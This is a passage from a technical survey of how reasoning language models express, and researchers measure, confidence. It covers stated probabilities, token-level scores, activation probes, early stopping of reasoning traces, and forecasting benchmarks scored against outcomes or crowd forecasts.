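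Rising confidence can explain both results. If the models were overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence on GPQA must then have risen by about 5 points, but accuracy rose by more. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning can strengthen belief in a wrong answer. But they did not report AUROC, so we can't tell whether confidence in right answers rose just as much.

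They then tried to reduce overconfidence by asking for the model's confidence again in a fresh session. The model received the question, the earlier trace and the answer, and the more critical prompts included an instruction to look for flaws. Asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, a model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. After reviewing the trace, it lowered its confidence to 20%.

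The critical prompts reduced ECE on average, most of all on SimpleQA, although Claude became more overconfident. Every model answered fewer than 40% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so a prompt that lowered all confidences equally would also have reduced ECE there. Without AUROC, we can't tell whether the critical prompts helped identify the wrong answers. They also make the model produce a new chain of reasoning, so they don't measure the confidence it had during the first one.

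Other studies often cited on this side are less relevant or weaker. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that larger thinking budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimate certainty. But the model was guessing how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in official reports, so the study didn't measure its confidence in its own answers.

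Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, predicted that expected calibration error (ECE) would fall with a little reasoning and rise with more. They wrote 47 trick questions and used prompts to vary how much Llama-3.1-8B reasoned. ECE was 0.044 without reasoning, then 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 as reasoning increased, which is nearly the reverse of the prediction. They tested a larger model only without reasoning. Just 42% of all responses were usable.

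The study's figures are also inconsistent. Without reasoning, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.49, so the ECE must be at least 0.49, but the reported ECE was 0.044. With the most reasoning, the gap was 0.245 but the reported ECE was 0.015. The study is therefore not good evidence for either side.

### Why the results differ

Podolak and Verma found that the difference between confidence in right and wrong answers on SimpleQA questions grew with more reasoning. Mei and colleagues also used questions from SimpleQA, but found that ECE got worse. Both results can be true because a model can get better at separating right from wrong answers while becoming too confident overall.

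The two studies also covered different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning and found most of the gain in the first few hundred tokens, while Mei and colleagues' lowest setting already included some reasoning. Early tokens may bring up alternatives the model would otherwise have missed, while later ones mostly repeat the case for an answer it has already chosen.

How the researchers lengthened the reasoning may also matter. Podolak and Verma added the word "Wait", which cues the model to doubt its previous conclusion, and they instructed the model not to overestimate its confidence. Mei and colleagues changed an effort setting or a token budget, which adds no such cue. This difference could help explain why confidence in wrong answers fell in one study and rose in the other.

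In a third situation, the model chooses how long to reason. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer traces were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Models tend to write more on harder problems, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy or confidence. Settling the dispute would require varying the reasoning budget on the same open-ended questions and reporting ECE, AUROC and average confidence in right and wrong answers at each budget.

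### Whether confidence follows the reasoning

A trace often contains its own signs of doubt, such as "perhaps" or "let me check", and it would be convenient to read confidence from these. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how well the wording of each step matches the model's internal confidence in that step. They did not ask for a probability that the final answer was right. A language model rated how decisive each step sounded, D, and they scored its faithfulness as

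F = 1 − |D − C|

where C is the internal confidence, also between 0 and 1. They estimated C in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities combined with hidden states, and from how often ten continuations from the same prefix agreed with the step.

The estimates often disagreed. Across traces, decisive wording had a correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with agreement among continuations. The faithfulness score F also depends on an arbitrary scaling choice. Gani and colleagues divided the raw token score by 8 to get C, so a raw score of 5.6 gives 0.70. Dividing by 10 would give 0.56, which would lower F from a perfect 1 to 0.86 for a step with a decisiveness of 0.70.

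Their comparison of models before and after reasoning training depends less on scaling. On graduate-level questions, training Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning traces lowered its average decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, measured by the hidden-state method, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The model had learned to write more hesitantly without becoming less confident, so hesitant wording is a poor substitute for asking it for a probability.

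Stated confidence may not respond to these hesitations either. Yang and colleagues studied 4-billion-parameter models that reason about images. They cut traces just before each hesitation, such as "wait", and again after the sentence that contained it. At both cuts, they asked for confidence in the model's final answer. In the standard model, the expected confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and showed no general tendency to fall.

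A hesitation doesn't always justify lower confidence, because the model may only be double-checking a correct step. The model also had to rate its final answer at points where it might not have reached that answer yet. To avoid these problems, Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they blocked the model's access to increasingly large parts of its finished trace. Confidence fell slightly as they blocked up to three quarters of the trace, then rose when they blocked all of it. The models were small and worked mostly on mathematics with images, so the result may not apply to larger text models such as the one in the Cleisthenes example. Running the same blocking test on those models would show whether it does.

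### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Researchers can also train a model to state better probabilities. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) measured how much a 7-billion-parameter model's sampled answers varied in meaning, and used questions with known answers to convert this variation into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a probability close to this one. On two sets of free-text factual questions, ECE fell from 42% to 7.2% and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, ECE fell from 32% to 3.2%, but AUROC reached only 0.67. The trained model gives its probability in a single reply, without the need for many samples.

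Better calibration doesn't guarantee a more informative confidence trajectory. Yang and colleagues tested a version of their 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for calibration. Its average ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.43 for the standard model, and its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.54. Blocking the whole trace lowered the standard model's confidence by 4 points on average but raised the trained model's by 1 point. The trained model may have learned to judge how hard a question is from the question and image alone. If so, its confidence could be well calibrated at every checkpoint without reflecting how the reasoning was going.

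## Reading confidence from token probabilities and internal activations

Stated confidence depends on what a model reports about itself. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also estimate confidence from the probability it gives to each possible next token and from its activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each position in the text. They can read both without adding a question to the trace or supplying answer options, but it is hard to establish what the resulting estimates measure confidence in.

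### Token-level confidence

Token-level confidence describes how strongly a model favours a few continuations at one position in the text. It works on any task because the vocabulary takes the place of an answer list: the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one. Entropy over these tokens is one measure. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use another, based on the k likeliest tokens:

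C = −(1/k) × Σ_j ln P(j)

C rises with confidence despite the minus sign. When one token has nearly all the probability, the logarithms of the other tokens' probabilities are large negative numbers, and the minus sign makes their contribution to C large and positive. With k = 4, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give C = 3.46, while four equal probabilities of 0.25 give C = 1.39. C can rank traces, but it is not a probability, so measuring its calibration error requires converting it to one first.

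The confidence score C is noisy at single tokens, so Fu and colleagues average it over sliding windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They score a trace by its least confident window, its least confident tenth of windows, or its last 2,048 tokens. They then choose the answer by a vote among traces for the same problem, giving more weight to more confident traces. With 512 traces per problem, GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 97.0% for an ordinary majority vote and 91.8% for a single trace. The gain over ordinary voting is equivalent to less than one of the test's 30 problems.

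Most of the benefit came from discarding traces. Weighting votes by average confidence over the whole trace changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT, another competition. The same rule lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on those problems from 92.9% to 88.9%.

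Fu and colleagues also stop weak traces early. They run 16 complete traces on a problem, set a threshold from the least confident window of each, and stop any later trace when confidence in its current window falls below that threshold. This reduced token use by up to 84.7%. Each problem has its own threshold, so the result doesn't show that C can be compared between easy and hard problems.

### Gains in confidence from start to finish

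Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, studied how token confidence changes along a trace. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and calculated

ΔC = mean C in the last tenth − mean C in the first tenth

Across 512 traces per problem sampled from four open models, C rose more on average in traces that ended correctly than in those that didn't. In some models it fell towards the end of incorrect traces, while in Gemma-3-27B it still rose, but less than in correct traces.

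Voting improved when the researchers added a multiple of ΔC to each trace's average confidence and gave less weight to the number of votes. Accuracy averaged 74.6% across the four models and four mathematics competitions, compared with 69.2% for a majority vote and 72.9% for Fu and colleagues' method based on confident endings. Each competition has 30 problems, so the 1.7-point lead over Fu and colleagues' method is about 8 of the 480 model-problem pairs. Accuracy fell to 70.2% when the researchers used only the confidence of the last tenth of each trace, so the starting level mattered. Leaving out the tokens that format the final answer made almost no difference.

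Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from training that rewards correct final answers. In their account, successful traces take different routes to the same answer, so training reinforces the last tokens more than the early ones. Failed traces end at many different answers. The researchers derive this effect from simplified assumptions and say other explanations are possible. They also left out Qwen3 because its training controls entropy, which would disrupt the pattern. Researchers should therefore check that ΔC separates right from wrong traces in a new model before relying on it. ΔC also can't be calculated until the trace has ended.

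*The Cost of Reasoning* found that the probability of the final answer rises about equally in right and wrong traces. That finding and this result can both be true, because ΔC averages over every token the model writes, including calculations, checks and linking words, rather than the answer alone. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

### Uncertain wording and settled answers

Token entropy doesn't measure how much a token affects the answer. If a model has solved a problem and begins its last sentence with "So", "Thus" or "Therefore", each with a probability of one third, the entropy at that word is ln 3 = 1.10 nats, although the choice doesn't affect the answer. If the model miscopies a minus sign and gives the wrong token a probability of 0.99, the entropy at that token is close to zero, although the mistake may change the answer.

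*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares token entropy with how often a trace ends correctly when continued from different points. The researchers cut traces at up to 128 line breaks, ran 16 continuations from each cut and recorded the share that ended correctly. They wanted to find points where the outcome was still open, because splitting a trace into several continuations during training is only useful there.

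On one AIME problem, the changes in success rate at the ten cuts with the highest entropy added up to 0.44. Six of these cuts were in a stretch where all the continuations were already correct. Ten cuts were also chosen by forcing an answer at each line break and looking for large changes from one line break to the next. The changes in success rate at those cuts added up to 1.56.

They then tested four models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. For each method, they joined the success rates at its ten chosen cuts with straight lines and measured how far the result was from the full curve. Entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks blindly. In all eight comparisons, the best method was one that tracked the model's answer. The margin was small on the science questions, where these methods had average errors between 5.94 and 5.99, compared with 6.04 for an outside language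 model that rated the importance of each step. The paper attributes entropy's failure to find the turning points to freedom of wording, but the comparison does not rule out other causes.

The forced-answer method in this study uses only the probabilities of the answer's first token, which can't distinguish answers that start with the same token, as 1997 and 1998 may. In the training experiments, using four tokens raised one model's average mathematics score from 23.3% to 26.8%.

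### How a trace raises the probability of its own answer

Measuring token probabilities only in the answer avoids most of the problem with wording. But by the time a model answers, its trace often already contains the answer, so the model can give those tokens high probability because it is repeating them, even if it has little confidence that the answer is right.

An experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* shows how strong this effect can become. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, 200 visual mathematics questions. After the model reasoned and answered, they asked it to reason further and answer again, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in the conversation. The probabilities of the first answers were clearly below 1, but after one more round they were close to 1 and stayed there. The paper says that accuracy did not improve, but gives no accuracy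 figures for the separate rounds.

In a second experiment, which used ordinary traces, the researchers hid every mention of the model's answer in its trace and recalculated that answer's probability. As a control, they hid an equal number of random tokens. They scored each version by its prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

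| Answer probability measured | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| After reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| After reasoning, answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| After reasoning, random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, which asks free-text questions about images, hiding the answer in the trace restored nearly all of the ranking quality lost to reasoning, so explicit mentions of the answer explain most of that loss. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, hiding the answer restored only a little. The researchers suggest that hiding tokens also breaks up the calculations, and that a trace can lead to one answer without naming it.

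Reading the probability of a forced answer takes less computation than sampling the answer many times, but late in a trace both methods mainly show which answer the preceding text has led up to. Agreement among complete runs was a more reliable measure. With ten runs per question on MathVista, the score for agreement rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with reasoning. Separate runs can reach different answers even if each gives its own answer a very high probability.

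### Training a probe

A probe relies neither on the model's words nor on its probability of repeating itself. Researchers train one as follows:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and grade each final answer.
2. Choose a layer and a checkpoint, and save the activations for every token up to that checkpoint.
3. Pool the activations into a summary of fixed size, since traces differ in length.
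4. Train a small classifier to predict the grade from the summary.
5. Choose the layer and the pooling method on a set of validation questions, then test the probe on questions that played no part in training or selection.

The probe's training and test sets must not share questions. If traces of one question appear in both, the probe can score well by recognising the question.

Sarfati and colleagues compared three kinds of pooling. Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. Covariance pooling records how strongly pairs of learned features occur together along the trace. The classifier then turns the summary φ into a probability,

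p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The penalty is −ln p if the answer was right and −ln(1 − p) if it was wrong, so a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 or 2.30. Over many answers, the average penalty is lowest when p equals the true success rate, which pushes the probe towards calibrated probabilities.

A probe that predicts a letter from A to D can't be used when the answer is a year or a person's name. A probe that predicts correctness outputs a single score, and the answer can take any form as long as it can be graded. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, graded free-text forecasts by using a language model to compare them with the known outcomes. But a correctness probe does not identify the model's answer. If the model switches from one wrong answer to another, a letter probe can show the change, while a correctness probe's score may stay at 0.2.

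*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* finds directions for confidence in a model's activations without training on grades. A language model wrote continuations of existing traces, some committing to an answer, some carrying on as before and some expressing doubt. The researchers averaged the change in activations for each kind, then subtracted the average for carrying on from the other two to get directions associated with gaining and losing confidence. To score a checkpoint, they multiplied its activations once by the chosen direction. In seven of eight comparisons, these scores located changes in the success rate better than entropy, fixed spacing or an outside judge. However, the scores are not on a probability scale, and the direction must be fitted again if the model's weights change.

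### Calibrated forecasts from a probe

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on all 36 layers of their 8-billion-parameter forecaster, at seven positions from the start of the reasoning trace to its end. Attention probes ranked answers well but were overconfident. The researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21, read late in the trace. On 3,020 forecasts for 302 questions, its calibration error was about half that of the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but far too high above that. Forecasts given 75% confidence came true only 44% of the time.

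They then repeated the method on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing their weights. They trained each probe on 11,835 traces from 3,945 questions. The mathematics rows in the table come from new probes, trained on one set of problems and tested on competition problems from the AIME and AMC. These results show that the method works in another subject, but not that a probe trained on forecasting can grade mathematics.

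| | Probe AUROC | Alternative AUROC | Probe ECE | Alternative ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, 8B forecaster | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Forecasting, GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| Forecasting, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B trained for calibration | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

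The forecasting rows compare the probe with the model's uncorrected stated confidence. This favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of graded answers. Using those answers to correct the stated confidence as well could have removed much of its calibration error. In the mathematics rows, Sarfati and colleagues did correct the alternatives, and the table shows the best one for each score. For the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected statements had a lower calibration error than the probe, but the probe ranked answers better.

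The forecaster's figure of 0.044 may also be slightly too good. Sarfati and colleagues' published comparison of layers, positions and pooling methods uses the same 3,020 forecasts as the final score, and they cite it as their reason for choosing covariance pooling. For the GLM models, they made these choices on separate validation questions, so those results are stronger evidence.

On news sources that were not in the training data, the forecaster's probe still outperformed stated confidence but became less accurate. Its calibration error was 0.064 on sports questions, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. A probe therefore needs a calibration check on each new source.

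A probe might also succeed by reading something the model has already written. The researchers cut every GLM trace before the final answer, but many traces still contained a draft answer or a stated probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, removing traces with draft answers left only 423 usable traces. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of stated confidence (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111), so the difference could be due to chance. For GLM-4.5-Air, removing traces that mentioned a probability left 1,747, and the probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher (0.069 to 0.149). Probes trained on shuffled grades performed near chance, and trace length did not explain GLM-4.5-Air's result.

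### What a probe can detect before reasoning starts

In the 8-billion-parameter forecaster, probes that read only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. This seems to contradict Podolak and Verma's claim that a model can't report its uncertainty until it has explored alternatives in text.

Before the reasoning trace starts, the activations are the same for all ten forecasts on a question. The probe therefore gives all ten the same probability, so it can separate easy questions from hard ones but not right forecasts from wrong ones on the same question. Separating questions by difficulty can be enough to produce a high AUROC. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in eight of ten runs and another in two of ten. A probe that gives 0.8 to every answer to the first question and 0.2 to every answer to the second has an AUROC of 0.80 and perfect calibration.

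The prompts also contained news articles. When an article mentioned the correct answer, the forecaster was right 86–94% of the time, compared with 26–33% otherwise, so the probe may partly detect whether the prompt contains good evidence. Podolak and Verma's questions came without articles, so their model had less information before it reasoned.

The result therefore shows that models can carry some information about their chance of success before they write out alternatives. They may still be unable to state that information without reasoning. The result also doesn't show whether a model has any signal about a particular answer's correctness before it reasons. To test what the reasoning trace adds, researchers could compare correct and incorrect runs on the same question and check how well probes separate them at successive points in the trace.

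### Deciding when to abandon a trace

A probe trained for one checkpoint gives one point of a trajectory. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a single probe that works at every token. It estimates

V_t = P(final answer is right | question, first t tokens)

which reinforcement-learning researchers call a value function. This is confidence in eventual success, not in the answer available now.

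Continuation sampling can estimate the chance that a prefix of a reasoning trace will end in a correct answer. Davidov and colleagues instead trained a probe on finished traces, labelling every prefix right or wrong according to how its trace ended. A single label is weak evidence of a prefix's chances, but across thousands of traces, the training loss is lowest when the probe predicts how often prefixes with similar activations end correctly. The probe is a two-layer network that reads the last layer's activations at the current token, so it adds very little computation.

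They use V to decide when to abandon a trace. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and giving up is worth r, the rule is to stop as soon as V falls below r. The value r could represent passing the question to a person or a stronger model. If the rule abandons a share α of questions and the model is right on a share S of the rest, the average reward is

J = αr + (1 − α)S

With r = 0.3, abandoning 40% of questions and getting 80% of the others right gives J = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60.

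Davidov and colleagues proved that, with exact values of V, this rule never does worse on average than finishing every trace, but it can still stop too soon. Suppose V is 0.25 now, but the next calculation will show whether the approach works, moving V to 1 a quarter of the time and to 0 otherwise. Stopping now gives a reward of 0.3. Deciding after the calculation gives an average reward of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, if there is no penalty for the extra tokens. Their comparison with rules that decide at a fixed point includes a correction for this kind of recovery in V.

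They tested the method on mathematics problems with models of about 4 and 7 billion parameters. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the results when each method abandoned 90% of the problems were:

| | Accuracy with no abandonment | Best fixed-point method | Stopping when V is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The fixed-point methods decided whether to abandon an attempt either before the model started or after a set number of tokens. The large gap suggests that activations during the trace contain information about that attempt that is missing at the start, whereas the forecaster's signal comes only from the prompt. When fewer attempts were abandoned, the method saved fewer tokens than deciding in advance, because it has to read part of the trace first.

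Probes trained on school mathematics worked nearly as well on the competition problems as probes trained on those problems, while probes trained on the competition problems transferred slightly less well to school mathematics. This test needed only the probe's ranking of the problems, not calibrated estimates, because Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to abandon a chosen share of them. Setting r from the real value of handing a question over would require calibrated estimates, and Davidov and colleagues say their probe's calibration could be improved.

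## Scoring intermediate confidence against later events

Scoring confidence against correctness requires an answer key, and a model may have learned the answers to older questions in training. Forecasting questions avoid this problem if the event happens after the model's training data ends. The model can reply in free text, and a researcher can save its answer and confidence at every checkpoint, then score them all when the question resolves, meaning its outcome is known.

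Prediction markets, where people trade on future events, supply many questions for this kind of scoring, but most have yes/no answers. A model can often guess these correctly even when its reasoning is poor. Lucky guesses are rarer on free-text questions, but markets supply few of these, so someone has to write them.

### Turning news articles into questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built OpenForesight, the set of free-text forecasting questions that Sarfati and colleagues used in their experiments. Language models wrote the questions from news articles in four steps:

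1. One model reads an article and writes up to three questions. Each has some background, a resolution date, a source that will settle it, and a short answer taken from the article.
2. Another model checks that the article supports the answer and that the answer is unambiguous, then keeps the best question.
3. The same model rewrites any wording that reveals the answer, and a text search removes questions that still contain it.
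4. A final filter removes numeric answers and questions that resolved before 2024.

One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. About 248,000 articles produced 745,000 draft questions, of which 52,183 were kept. More than 40% of the questions selected in step 2 contained the text of the answer, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid this.

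The forecasting model receives a question and up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the resolution date. It gives a short answer and the probability that the answer is right. Another language model judges whether the answer matches the true one, counting "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same person. Chandak and colleagues compared two judge models on answers to 207 questions. The two judges agreed on about 97% of cases, and the researchers agreed with them on over 95%.

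### Scoring an answer and its probability

If the model gives its answer a probability q, Chandak and colleagues' score is

S = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and S = −q² if it is wrong

The score S runs from −1 to 1, and an answer with a probability of zero always scores 0. Averaged over many questions, S equals accuracy minus the Brier score. A model that always answered "unknown" with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score but an S of 0, and only right answers can score above 0.

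Suppose the answer's true chance of being right is p. The expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

which is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the likeliest answer and reporting its true probability. But the reward for a long shot is tiny: an answer with a 10% chance earns an average of 0.01. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a separate reward for accuracy reduced this to about 4%.

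They scored only final answers, but the rule works equally well at checkpoints if the researcher makes the model answer at each one and asks how likely that answer is to be right. One of their questions was who would wear the overall leader's yellow jersey after stage eight of the 2025 Tour de France. The table shows invented replies at three checkpoints and their scores under different outcomes.

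| Checkpoint | Answer | Probability | Score if Pogačar leads | Score if Vingegaard leads | Score if another rider leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jonas Vingegaard | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Jonas Vingegaard | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 3 | Tadej Pogačar | 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

Pogačar was the leader, so the scores are −0.25, −0.09 and 0.84. The score improved at the second checkpoint because the model became less confident in a wrong answer, and again at the third because it changed to the right one.

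A single pair leaves out the model's other candidates. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, extended the rule to several answers:

S = 1 − Σ_a (p(a) − y_a)²

where y_a is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. The sum covers every answer the model reported, plus the true answer if the model left it out, with a probability of zero. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) treats unreported answers the same way. Suppose the model had also given Pogačar 0.25 at the second checkpoint. Its score would be 1 − 0.30² − 0.75² = 0.35 instead of −0.09. This version can score an answer distribution from forced answers or continuations, once the researcher has grouped the answers by meaning.

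### Why one outcome says little about an update

If Vingegaard had been the leader, the change at the third checkpoint would have lowered the score from 0.51 to −0.36, even though the model's reasons for changing its answer would have been no better or worse. If the evidence at that point supported a 60% chance for Pogačar, 30% for Vingegaard and 10% for everyone else, changing the answer would raise the expected score by 0.27, but the actual score would still fall 40% of the time.

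Smaller updates are even harder to assess. Suppose a model raises its probability for an answer from 0.50 to 0.60, and the true probability is 0.60. Its score rises by 0.09 if the answer is right and falls by 0.11 if it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.01. The standard deviation of the change in score is 0.098, so about 380 independent questions with the same update would be needed for the average gain to reach twice its standard error.

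Studies often use fewer questions than this. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared four models on 144 resolved prediction-market questions. The best three had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.220, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 research runs on 30 prediction-market questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Runs with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal such errors at all, but 30 questions are too few to support that claim. A larger sample might show that flawed runs do somewhat worse on average, but it still wouldn't identify which updates were flawed.

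### Comparing updates with a human crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' updates with changes in a human crowd's forecast instead of with outcomes. If news raises the chance of an event from 10% to 20%, a model should raise its forecast too, even if the event never happens.

The EVOLVECAST test has 1,613 pairs, each with a yes/no question and a news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and each had at least 100 forecasts. The researchers treated a new user comment as a sign that something relevant might have happened. They searched for news from the week before the comment and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment.

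Each model gave a probability of "Yes" as of the day the question opened, p₀, and another as of the day of the news, p₁, after seeing the headline. With h₀ and h₁ as the crowd's confidence on the same days, the main measures are:

- **Direction:** how often the model's change and the crowd's have the same label (up, down or still).
- **Size:** the average of [(p₁ − p₀) − (h₁ − h₀)]².
- **Distance from the crowd:** the average of (p₁ − h₁)² − (p₀ − h₀)², which is positive if the gap between the model and the crowd grew.

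For example, if the crowd's forecast rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and the model's falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the model's direction is wrong and its size error is 0.10² = 0.01.

Yuan and colleagues tested three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series and, for each, an ordinary model from the same family. They measured confidence by asking the models for a rating from 1 to 10 and by reading the token probabilities of a yes/no answer. The last two columns use the ratings.

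| Model | Direction, stated | Direction, token probabilities | Size error | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, ordinary | 24% | 23% | 0.026 | +0.024 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 25% | 25% | 0.026 | +0.023 |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 26% | 25% | 0.026 | +0.023 |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 35% | 34% | 0.023 | +0.021 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 22% | 21% | 0.027 | +0.024 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 34% | 33% | 0.024 | +0.021 |

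Another measure, based on percentage changes, ranks the models' stated forecasts in the same order as the size error. The reasoning models matched the crowd's label more often than the ordinary ones, but even the best model was barely above the one-third rate expected from choosing among the three labels at random. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but change their forecasts too little. The table does not support the claim about direction, and a squared error can't show whether a change was too small or too large.

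Models did better when the researchers asked them directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Agreement rose to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 49% for the 8-billion one. Both tended to answer "still", meaning no change, so part of the gain may come from cases where the crowd's forecast didn't move. When these models stated forecasts instead, showing them every headline since the question opened, rather than only the latest, lowered agreement by 3 points for each model. Adding the crowd's current forecast to the prompt did not help either.

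Yuan and colleagues also tried clustering sampled answers by meaning with the smallest reasoning model. Agreement on direction was 24.7% with clustering and 25.2% without it. Yes/no answers almost always form two clusters, so clustering adds no information. This result doesn't show whether clustering would help on free-text questions.

### How far to trust the crowd

The design of EVOLVECAST makes some of these results hard to interpret. It measures the change in the crowd's forecast over the whole period since the question opened, but its main test gives the model only one headline from that period. A model could respond sensibly to the headline and still disagree with a crowd that had read much more. The model's ratings also move in steps of about ten points, while even a one-point change in the crowd's forecast counts as movement.

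There is also a problem of scale. Yuan and colleagues convert the crowd's probability P into a confidence

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂(2P)))

which can't exceed 0.73. If the crowd moves from 50% to 90%, h rises only from 0.50 to 0.70. A model that made exactly the same move as the crowd would have a size error of 0.04, larger than any average in the table. They also define P as the probability of the correct outcome, while the model's figure is the probability of "Yes". Unless they converted one to match the other, the directions would be reversed on every question that resolved "No".

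Newer results suggest that stronger models follow crowd forecasts more closely. Tao and colleagues compared Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecasts with prediction-market prices every two days. When the model kept notes between forecasts, 59% of its updates went in the same direction as the market's, and they were about 76% as large. When it had no memory of its earlier forecasts, the figures were 50% and 124%. Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's updates on Nepal's choice of prime minister closely followed a prediction market, with a slight lag.

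Market prices are a reasonable standard in that they were more accurate than the models in Tao and colleagues' test, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.208 for the best model. But traders can use information that the model never receives. For one album, the projections of first-week sales in the search results were at most 46,000 copies, while the market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000, but moving to 99% would not have been a reasonable response to the evidence the model had.

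Comparing a model's confidence with a crowd's also requires a crowd forecast on the same question. Metaculus and prediction markets give probabilities for fixed outcomes, so there is usually no crowd distribution to compare with a model's free-text answers.

### New evidence and further reasoning

When a model reads a headline and then reasons about it, either the news or the extra reasoning can change its forecast. Measuring the effect of reasoning alone requires keeping the evidence the same. Sarfati and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer each question both immediately and after reasoning, using the same articles. Its average stated confidence per question was nearly the same both ways (rank correlation of 0.90), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

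New evidence had a larger effect in Goel and colleagues' simulation, in which models forecast 330 events from early 2026 while news articles arrived day by day. GPT-5.5 reached an accuracy of 24.8% with daily news and 17.9% when the archive stayed as it was on the first day. Without new articles, the model kept revising its forecasts and became more confident, but its average score ended below zero, worse than if it had made no forecasts. This shows that confidence can grow without new events to justify it, though it was not a pure test of reasoning because the model could still search the old archive for articles it had missed.

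GPT-5.5 also forecast better at higher reasoning settings, but it made many more tool calls at high effort, so it probably found more evidence as well. That could explain why this result seems to conflict with the small gain that Sarfati and colleagues found. The effects of reasoning and new evidence are also hard to separate in records of an agent's research. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecaster that writes down a probability and a summary of its evidence at every step. A change between two steps may reflect a new document, more thought about old ones, or both.

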